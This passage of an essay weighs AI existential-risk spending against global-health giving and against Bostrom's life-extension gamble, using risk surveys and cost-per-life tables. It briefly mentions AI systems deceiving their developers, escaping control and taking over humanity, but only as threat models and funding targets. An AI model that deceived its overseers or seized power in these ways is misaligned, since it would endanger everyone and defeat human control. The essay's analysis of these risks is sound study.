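| Risk before spending | Best share of GDP, present lives only | Best share of GDP, future counted tenfold | Remaining risk, present lives only | Remaining risk, future counted tenfold |
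|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, units as published | 16% | 40% | 0.67% | 0.53% |
| 1%, units corrected | 0% | 17% | 1% | 0.66% |
| 5%, units corrected | 8% | 34% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 10%, units corrected | 16% | 40% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| 20%, units corrected | 23% | 47% | 12.0% | 10.4% |

In the first row, multiplying the stakes by eleven raises spending only about two and a half times. Each further year's GDP removes half as much risk as the one before, so stakes eleven times as high justify spending only about three and a half more years' GDP. The increase falls to about two and a half years' GDP because giving up a dollar matters more to people who have less left to live on. Jones assumes that someone living on 60% of their income values an extra dollar 2.8 times as much as someone living on all of it.

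The remaining risk changes even less, because no amount of spending can bring it below 0.5%. The amount the present generation would spend for its own sake already removes two-thirds of the risk that spending can remove.

The corrected rows support Shulman and Thornley's claim that a policy based on present lives would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, but only if the risk is high. At a risk of 20%, the present-person budget achieves 83% of the reduction that the longtermist budget does. At 10% it achieves 71%, and at 5% about half. At 1%, the level that Nanda thought was enough to settle the matter, the present-person budget is zero, while the longtermist budget is still 17% of GDP. Adding Jones's modest altruism, which counts only one future generation, would raise the best share at a 1% risk from zero to about 5%.

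A weight of ten is low for a longtermist. With a weight of 12,500, from Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious population estimate, the corrected equation gives a best share of about 79% of GDP for ten years if the risk starts at 1%. This would lower the risk to 0.502%, compared with 0.66% at a weight of ten. Shulman and Thornley warned about this kind of extreme sacrifice, and most of the spending would reduce the risk very little.

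### How much risk a dollar removes

All these results depend on the assumption that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk. Jones did not base this assumption on data, and his slides from July 2025 list the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly large figure without considering how much risk the spending would remove. In its model, a planner facing even the lowest risk estimates among AI experts would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, in exchange for complete safety. No available measure provides that.

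Jones's assumption may well be too pessimistic for small budgets. He treats the first billion dollars as hardly more useful than the thousandth billion, although a new field can usually fund its best projects first. At his baseline rate, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 points. That is more than twenty times as much, but they start from a total risk nearly twice as high and would spend most of the money on pandemics. Neither estimate is based on measured results from AI safety work. If early safety spending worked even three times as well as Jones assumes, some of it would be worthwhile for people alive today at a risk of 1%.

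A deeper difficulty is that it may be wrong to treat reducing the risk as a matter of spending. The economist Danial Lashkari, in a discussion of Jones's paper, pointed out that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Most of the proposals he had seen would also affect how AI develops. People would therefore have to wait for some of AI's benefits or do without them, and Jones's model doesn't include that loss. The model takes the development of AI as given, whereas in an earlier paper Jones asked how much risk is worth accepting for AI's benefits.

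Joshua Gans, another economist, took this objection further after hearing Jones present the paper. Gans argued that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that people will not do this because AI is too valuable to them. If he is right, a large research budget would achieve little, and the percentages in Jones's model would have no practical use. But his first claim is too strong, since nobody has shown that research on understanding and controlling AI systems cannot help. His second claim is a prediction about politics, and AI companies have since begun to discuss slowing down. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow development and use the time for safety research.

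Gans also doubted the size of the risk. He argued that a superintelligence would kill people only if they threatened it, and that people would not threaten something so useful. This addresses only one motive, since an AI that wanted people's land or energy could be dangerous even if nobody threatened it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects more generally that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans and does not examine its incentives.

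Gan's own model measures the resources used for safety in computing power instead of money. An AI company divides its computers among serving customers, building more capable models and making them safer. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. If the company makes most of the extra safety effort early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These reductions are much larger than any in Jones's baseline, and they require a much smaller sacrifice. Gan describes them as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they show how far opinions about the effectiveness of safety work can differ but can't settle who is right.

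*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger once that AI arrives. A government that simply subsidised AI companies could therefore increase the risk. Jones rules this out by assuming that every dollar goes to safety and does some good.

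### What governments and donors pay now

Governments do not seem to value protection against extinction as highly as Jones assumes. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier compared AI with asteroids, which can also destroy a city or end civilisation. She estimated that the United States had spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence and had lowered the ten-year risk to its population by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would give. If people valued safety from AI at the same rate, the corrected threshold for spending anything would rise from 2.4% to about 24%.

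Chevalier offers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may have trouble judging very small probabilities. Each country can also leave others to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. She expects this last problem to be worse for AI, because a country that refuses to slow down could profit from others' restraint. Neither moral view removes that temptation, although a longtermist government would have more reason to act alone.

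Low spending is harder to excuse for asteroid defence than for AI safety, because asteroid defence has a technology that works. AI safety receives more money than asteroid defence, but far less than Jones recommends. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main philanthropic funders, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The figures count some money twice and exclude government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

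Even so, $1.8 billion is only about 0.006% of American GDP. Jones told Stanford's business school that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who reported the interview. In his 2026 talk, Jones said that a smaller figure, $100 billion or a third of 1% of GDP, was easy to justify.

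Whether spending $100 billion is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the risk. At $10 million per life, and counting only Americans alive today, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 34,000. At the effectiveness in Jones's own baseline, it would lower the chance by only about one in 90,000, so it would not be worthwhile. Someone who also counted the future, and valued it at ten times the lives of present Americans, would need a reduction of only one in 370,000 and would approve the spending. The $1.8 billion that philanthropists expect to give in 2026 would be worthwhile for present Americans alone if it lowered the risk by about one in two million.

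Both groups can therefore support a much larger budget before they disagree about when to stop. But Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the largest donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a fall in the value of AI companies could shrink the safety budget, whatever the donors think about future generations.

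## A charitable grant when the probability of catastrophe is low

A government that will pay millions of dollars to prevent one death can justify spending on quite small risks. A charitable donor needs a larger risk to justify a grant, because the same money could buy malaria nets or vaccinations for some of the world's poorest children. As the probability of catastrophe falls, an AI safety grant saves fewer people alive today in expectation, and below some probability the nets save more. A longtermist can still prefer the AI grant at much lower probabilities, but how much lower depends on how long humanity would survive without the catastrophe.

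### Where malaria nets become the better buy

Suppose a donor gives $1 billion to AI safety, and the work removes a hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone. A risk of 10% would fall to 9.9%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, at about $120 each. If the initial risk is ten times lower, saving a life costs ten times as much.

| Risk before the grant | Chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe | Present lives saved in expectation | Cost per present life |
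|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $120 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $1,200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | $120,000 |

According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the average cost of saving a life through grants it directed from 2022 to 2024 ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. The AI grant saves as many when the risk of catastrophe is about 0.24%. If the risk is lower, a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy the nets. The break-even risk is 0.35% at $3,500 per life and 0.22% at $5,500.

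A donor with a billion dollars might pay more per life saved than GiveWell's average. In a guide updated in November 2025, GiveWell says it directed $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024, enough to save about 340,000 lives. It expects the cost per life to rise if funding grows quickly, because the best opportunities get funded first. If the extra billion saved lives at $8,000 each, the AI grant would be the better choice at any risk of catastrophe above 0.15%.

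A longtermist can use the same formula but also count future people. Adding 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, the most cautious estimate in Greaves and MacAskill, lowers the crossing point to about one in five million.

### Later dangers and less effective grants

These figures assume that the catastrophe would happen immediately. People alive today would lose fewer years of life in a later one, whereas the nets mostly save young children, who have nearly their whole lives ahead.

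To see how much this matters, suppose for simplicity that people's ages are spread evenly from 0 to 75, everyone dies at 75, and a child saved from malaria gains 70 years.

| Years until the catastrophe | Today's people still alive | Crossing point, counting lives | Crossing point, counting years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.24% | 0.46% |
| 25 | 67% | 0.37% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.73% | 4.1% |

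The actual world population is younger than this, so the true figures would be somewhat lower, and lower still if a successful AI could greatly extend the lives of people now alive. But for a donor who counts years of life and expects the danger in fifty years, even a 4% risk does not justify the AI grant.

The crossing point is just as sensitive to what the money achieves. If the billion dollars removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a hundredth, the crossing point would rise from 0.24% to 2.4%. Nobody has measured either fraction. Philanthropists already expect to give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, so the field's best opportunities would already have some funding before a new donor arrived. One commenter on Lifland's 2022 post guessed that after the first billion dollars, further donations would do 10 to 100 times less good. If that guess is right, the crossing point for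 a new donor could be from 2.4% to 24%.

### Lewis's and Lifland's estimates

Gregory Lewis (2018) made one of the first detailed estimates of this kind in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He asked whether preventing extinction was still worthwhile for someone who gave no weight to the happy people who might otherwise be born. He put the immediate loss from extinction at 247 billion years of life, based on 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left each. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, and a project that cost $1 billion a year and lowered that risk by a hundredth while it was funded.

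Lewis estimated a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He called this a good buy compared with additional healthcare in rich countries, but not as good as the best global health programmes. GiveWell's charities save a year of a child's life for roughly $70.

The cost is so high because each billion dollars reduces the risk for only one year. A 1% risk spread over a century is 0.01% a year, so Lewis's project belongs in the bottom row of the first table, not the 1% row. His mean probably also makes the project look too expensive, because he averaged the cost across many simulations, and the runs in which the money achieves little have very high costs per year of life saved. He expected $1 billion to save about 330,000 years of life, or $3,000 each, which is still about forty times as expensive as the malaria charities.

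Most of the disagreement in the comments was about facts. One commenter assumed a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within fifty years and a billion-dollar programme that would remove a hundredth of that risk, and calculated a cost of $125 per life saved. Another thought Lewis had left out a large benefit, because work against extinction also prevents smaller disasters, which are much more likely. That could make the work ten times as valuable for people alive today.

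Lifland later compared several causes, again counting only present lives. He estimated that saving a life costs $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through preventing engineered pandemics, $1,250 through preventing nuclear war and $4,500 through global health. The AI figure assumes that spending $3 billion over thirty years would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. If the initial risk were below about 0.8% and his other assumptions held, AI safety would cost more per life saved than global health.

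Lifland estimated that AI work was twelve times as cost-effective as global health work, but he concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk might still require caring about future people. He thought the estimates were too uncertain for a twelvefold gap to be decisive, and the figure for animal welfare work was $450, almost the same as for AI. The pandemic figure shows how uncertain the estimates were. The study he used implied about $104,000 per life, and he divided that by roughly a hundred because its authors had called their estimate conservative.

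The replies mostly made the case for AI safety look weaker. One critic noticed that Lifland's range for existential risk work in general, $125 to $1,250 per life, came from a proposed threshold for what donors should be willing to pay, not from any project's results. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk was much harder to reduce than Lifland assumed. He thought that the work might be more cost-effective than malaria nets only if the value of future people is counted, but that it would probably pass a government's cost-benefit test without counting them.

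### Current estimates of the risk

Most recent surveys report estimates well above 0.25%. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) polled 59 people in February 2026, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The lowest estimate was 5%, about twenty times the crossing point. But people who work on a danger are more likely than others to believe in it, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views.

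AI researchers as a whole are less worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites for comparison a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for much the same outcome. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models, but their answers add little because the models learned about the subject from human writing.

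All these surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, which many people might survive. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in a comment on the February survey, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. If he is right, a donor who counts present lives would need a takeover risk of about 0.5%, rather than 0.25%, to justify the grant. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is still above that threshold.

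Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, give much lower figures. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they and a group of experts estimated the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters' AI figure is above the crossing point for an immediate catastrophe, but probably below it for one spread over the rest of the century. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, participants' estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

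The institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered disasters in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Experts in the 2022 tournament thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a disaster of at least this size. If that ratio still holds, the 2026 answers imply an extinction risk of about 0.25% with slow progress and 1.25% with rapid. The slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, already looks out of date.

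Some well-informed people think the risk is far smaller. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an estimate of less than 0.01% from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. At that level, the AI grant would cost at least $120,000 per present life. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives a reason to doubt the higher estimates. Many arguments for an AI takeover start from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money is also useful for almost any goal, but most people who want it wouldn't rob a bank, because they care about other things too. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower all of humanity to get it.

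Thorstad thinks that existing examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals fall far short of showing this. He also points out that language models understand human instructions much better than the simple systems in many of those examples, though an AI system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. His objection is a good reason not to treat takeover as the default outcome, but a weaker reason to put the risk below 0.25%, which requires more than 99.75% confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

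How much a donor thinks the work reduces the risk may matter as much as how large they think the risk is. If another billion dollars would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the 1.25% implied by the 2026 survey are too low to justify the AI grant when counting only people alive today. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would justify it only if the danger were fairly near in time.

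### Disasters that leave survivors

When the risk of extinction is low, a donor who cares about people alive today may still have good reason to fund AI safety work aimed at disasters short of extinction. The experts' 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity amounts to 41 million deaths in expectation, as many as a 0.5% chance of extinction. A $1 billion grant that removed a hundredth of this risk would save lives at about $2,400 each, about half the cost of the malaria charities. A donor who puts the chance of extinction at only 0.1% could still choose this grant.

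Such a donor would look for the most likely ways AI could kill hundreds of millions of people, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war started by a faulty military system. Smaller accidents would not justify the money, because $1 billion has to save 200,000 lives and preventing an accident that kills fifty people hardly contributes to that total. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. Preventing such events may still be worthwhile for economic reasons.

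A longtermist would usually put the money into preventing takeover and extinction, because humanity would probably recover from a smaller disaster. The grant might fund research on whether an AI system is deceiving its developers or could escape their control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, used the same reasoning on Twitter when he told OpenAI's Sam Altman why AI is more worrying than engineered pandemics. Even a terrible pandemic, he argued, might spare 0.01% of people, and humanity could recover.

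This preference depends on whether survivors could rebuild. Suppose the chance of direct extinction is 0.1% and the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is 5%. If one in fifty such disasters led to a permanent collapse, the two dangers would threaten the distant future equally. A longtermist who is pessimistic about recovery could then fund the same work against survivable disasters as someone who cares only about people alive today.

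### Whether survival would last

The longtermist case for funding AI safety at very low risk assumes that a long future would follow. In an earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who are pessimistic about existential risk cannot take this for granted. His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

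*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

In this model, removing a given fraction of the current century's risk is worth that fraction of a century, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk therefore does as much good as halving a 2% risk. Halving the 20% risk is more likely to prevent extinction, but the people it saves live in a more dangerous world, where their descendants are likely to die out soon afterwards.

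The $1 billion grant can still be worthwhile under this limit. Suppose the grant removed a hundredth of all existential risk this century, and each century contains ten billion lives. It would be worth 100 million lives, at $10 each, which is far less than it costs to save a life with malaria nets. The case for the grant is weaker when AI is a small danger and other dangers are large. A grant that reduces only AI risk then has little risk to remove, and the other dangers shorten the future it protects.

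The next table applies Thorstad's formula to that situation, treating AI as a single danger this century and leaving the other risks unchanged. This calculation is not in his paper.

| Background existential risk per century | Expected length of the future | Cost per future life if the AI risk is 0.01% | AI risk below which malaria nets are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | $25,000 | 0.05% |
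| 1% | 99 centuries | $1,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | $100 | 0.0002% |

A longtermist who puts the AI risk at 0.01% and the background risk at 20% per century should therefore choose the nets, just as someone who cares only about present people would. The longtermist's crossing point is below the 0.24% for present lives in every row, but in the first row it is only about five times lower.

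Longtermists can reply that later centuries will be more valuable than this one. Thorstad finds that this strengthens the case for reducing risk much less when risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, but almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%.

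A better reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only three, because humanity will probably not survive to the end of it. Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

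Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. New technologies created today's risks, and later ones may create more. He is not convinced by the hope that humanity will become wiser, or by an economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. But he sets aside the possibility most relevant to this grant, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by helping humanity manage other risks. If AI would do that, surviving its arrival could secure a very long future, and the bottom row of the table would be more accurate than the top.

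### Small chances of an enormous benefit

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), Christian Tarsney asks how far the case for longtermism depends on tiny probabilities. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health work would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney considers this figure far too low, but chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

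Even if the work succeeds, some later event could cancel its effect. A different catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had died out. In Tarsney's model of a civilisation that spreads through space, the existential risk grant is better only if the yearly chance of such an event is below about 0.0135%, or one in 7,400. If humanity stays on Earth, the yearly chance has to be below about one in 80 million.

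Uncertainty helps the longtermist here because the optimistic possibilities are so valuable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events will happen no more than once in a million years. These small probabilities are enough to make the existential risk grant 47 times as good as public health work. But almost all of the grant's expected value comes from outcomes that will almost certainly never happen. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if people are willing to maximise expected value even in such cases, but he is uneasy about whether they should.

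Even at an AI risk of 0.01%, the $1 billion grant reduces the danger 50,000 times as much per dollar as Tarsney's example does. If that improvement lasted for the next thousand years, a longtermist using Tarsney's Earth-bound model would favour the grant as long as the yearly chance of a cancelling event was below about 0.06%, or 6% per century. This argument doesn't depend on humans settling space.

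Donors who distrust small probabilities have a reason to hesitate over the AI grant, whether or not they care about future generations. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.24%, the AI grant and the nets save the same number of present lives in expectation. But the AI grant then has only about a 1-in-41,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the nets would almost certainly save many thousands of children. Someone who wants to be fairly confident of helping anyone at all might therefore choose the nets even if the risk of catastrophe were much higher.

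## A gamble on much longer lives for people now alive

The comparison with malaria nets assumed that people who escape an AI catastrophe live lives of ordinary length. Many people who want superintelligence expect it to bring radical life extension, medicine that stops or reverses ageing, so that people now alive could live for centuries. If they are right, people alive today would lose far more than their remaining decades in a catastrophe, but they would also lose those centuries if nobody ever built superintelligence. In Bostrom's simplest model of this trade-off, launching superintelligence immediately would raise existing people's life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing them all.

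### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some critics do, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, while nobody is safe now. About 170,000 people die every day, and unless medicine changes radically, almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

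He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient will have many years of better health. Such a patient might sensibly accept a risk that would be absurd for someone healthy.

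The analogy suits the present-person view, on which humanity matters only as a collection of patients. But patients choose for themselves, while whoever launched superintelligence would choose for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the choice will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for this kind of risk. Other people also survive when a patient dies in surgery, but superintelligence could kill everyone.

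### How the model reaches 97%

The model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it, the average person alive today has 40 years left. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Someone who faces that risk every year lives another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

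If the probability of catastrophe is *x*, launching gives a life expectancy of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, people would get 140 more years on average, although nine times out of ten they would get none.

Bostrom also allows for a change in the quality of life. If a year after a successful launch is worth *k* times as much as a year now, and people can then expect *L* more years, launching is better when

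*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ (*k* × *L*)

He applies this rule to life expectancies of 1,400 and 60 years. The table adds a smaller gain of five years.

| Remaining life expectancy after success | Highest acceptable risk, same quality of life | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% | 56% | 91% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |

In the 60-year case, AI cures many diseases but not ageing. The limit falls to 33%, so the most extreme result depends on radical life extension. But even a gain of five years would justify an 11% risk, about twice the median AI researcher's estimate. Someone who counts only years of life would not need to believe in 1,400-year lifespans to prefer launching now to never launching.

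These limits are averages, and younger people have more to lose. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, an 80-year-old with ten years left would gain from the gamble at any risk below 67%, while a child with 65 years left would gain only if the risk were below 24%.

### More money or more years

Before he wrote about safety spending, Charles Jones asked a similar question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagined an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone. He found that the highest acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In a second version, the AI also cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

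| Value of an extra dollar once income has doubled | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|
| About half as much | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones considers the lower two rows more realistic. In those rows, well-off people gain little from becoming richer. Even immediate infinite wealth would raise the limit in the middle row only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Extra years of life do not lose value in the same way, because a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones said that halving mortality moves the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more".

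Jones's calculation includes people who are not yet born. But the discount rate and the birth rate affect his equation only through the difference between them, which he sets at 1%, so the same results hold for someone who ignores future births and discounts later years by 1% annually. With Bostrom's two mortality rates in place of Jones's, the equation gives a limit of about 70% in both of the lower rows. Most of the gap between 70% and 97% comes from the discounting.

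*The Economics of p(doom)* models a gamble in which greater wealth is the only benefit. Its planner discounts the future at 3% a year and expects a successful AI to raise growth from 1.75% to 30%. If an extra dollar loses half its value each time income doubles, the planner accepts up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction. The limit falls to 0.28% (misprinted in the paper as 0.0028%) if the dollar loses about two-thirds of its value, and to about one in 87,000 if it loses three-quarters.

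The last two limits are probably too low. They apply to a world where people already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is the consumption at which the model treats life as no better than death. People that rich already have over 99% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them, so almost any risk is too much. If people today consumed 50 times the subsistence level, the same formulas would give limits of about 9% and 1%, in the same range as Jones's. Either way, economic growth alone is a weak reason for people alive today to risk extinction, and the case for accepting a large risk depends on their living longer.

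### Whether the longer lives would arrive

No existing treatment stops human ageing, so the 1,400-year figure is a forecast that depends on technology superintelligence would have to invent. Bostrom expects this technology to regrow lost neurons, destroy tumours without side effects and restore old bodies to youthful health. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today" but agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if the superintelligence is aligned.

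The treatments might take a long time to reach people. Bostrom notes that medical discoveries made by AI systems just short of superintelligence would still need long clinical trials and then worldwide distribution. The same delays could follow the launch of superintelligence, but they make little difference to the choice between launching now and never launching. If treatment arrived twenty years after the launch, about 39% of people alive today would die before it came, at Bostrom's mortality rate, and the limit would fall only from 97% to 95%.

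Doubt about whether the treatments would work also matters less than one might expect. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives, and otherwise left life expectancy at 40 years, the limit would still be 77%, and with a 1% chance it would be 25%. The possible gain is so large that even a small chance of it is worth a great deal, at least to someone who maximises expected years. Donors who distrust Tarsney's argument because it relies on tiny probabilities of an enormous future have the same reason to distrust this one, even though everyone who would benefit is already alive.

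A more damaging possibility is that people could get much longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that ordinary research or specialised medical AI might produce effective treatments for ageing, which could justify waiting much longer, but he does not estimate how likely this is. Suppose such treatments have a 25% chance of arriving in time for a typical person now alive. Life expectancy without superintelligence is then 380 years instead of 40, and the limit falls to 73%. If a successful launch would raise the chance of a 1,400-year life only from 25% to 50%, the limit is 47%. If anyone knew how to build an AI that could do medical research without threatening humanity, it would therefore be far more attractive than the gamble.

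### Whether 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40

The 97% limit is based on valuing every year equally, so that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Few people seem to feel this way about their own lives. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, though someone who values all years equally should be indifferent.

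His more elaborate models allow for this by making each additional year worth slightly less than the one before. The rate of decline, which he takes from health economics research, implies that people would accept up to a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse a risk that high. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes just over five doublings, so the highest risk a person would accept for one doubling also determines the highest they would accept for the whole gamble, provided that they would accept the same risk each time.

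| Highest risk of death accepted to double one's remaining life | Highest risk accepted to go from 40 years to 1,400 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 2% | 10% |

Discounting later years out of impatience has a similar effect. At 3% a year, the rate Bostrom uses in many of his calculations, 1,400 expected years are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40. The limit for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%, or to 72% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

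Some people think a life is complete at about seventy, so that dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little benefit. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. On this view, most people would gain little from superintelligence lengthening their lives, and young people would have a lot to lose, since a failed launch would take away years they could otherwise expect to live. The remaining reason to gamble would be to make life better. Making life twice as good without lengthening it would justify a risk of death of up to 50%, and making it 10% better would justify a risk of up to about 9%.

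Bostrom thinks the full cup view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that usually come with it. Someone with a healthy body, living friends and a promising future might want to go on living as much at seventy as at thirty. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds of patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show how they would value a thousand extra years, or how much risk they would take to get them.

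### Concern for children and for the world

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom agreed, but on children he replied that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait for a cure. In the paper he suggests that concern for children and concern for parents roughly cancel out.

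This answer works for children already alive, whose years the model counts, but not for the children and grandchildren people hope to have, or for the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom said that addressing this wish would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he left for possible future work.

A small addition to his model shows how much it could matter. If people discount later years by 3%, the limit falls from 44% to 28% when they value humanity's survival beyond their own deaths as much as all of their own remaining ordinary life. It falls to about 7% when they value it ten times as much. They need not be longtermists in the usual sense, because the concern belongs to people alive today. But the present-person view counts this concern only if events after a person's death can make that person's life go worse, which many philosophers doubt.

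### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Another critic in the discussion started from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The critic thought that nearly everyone would find the policy horrifying, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the launch. The policy would leave about 250 million people who could have children and rebuild, while the launch would probably leave nobody.

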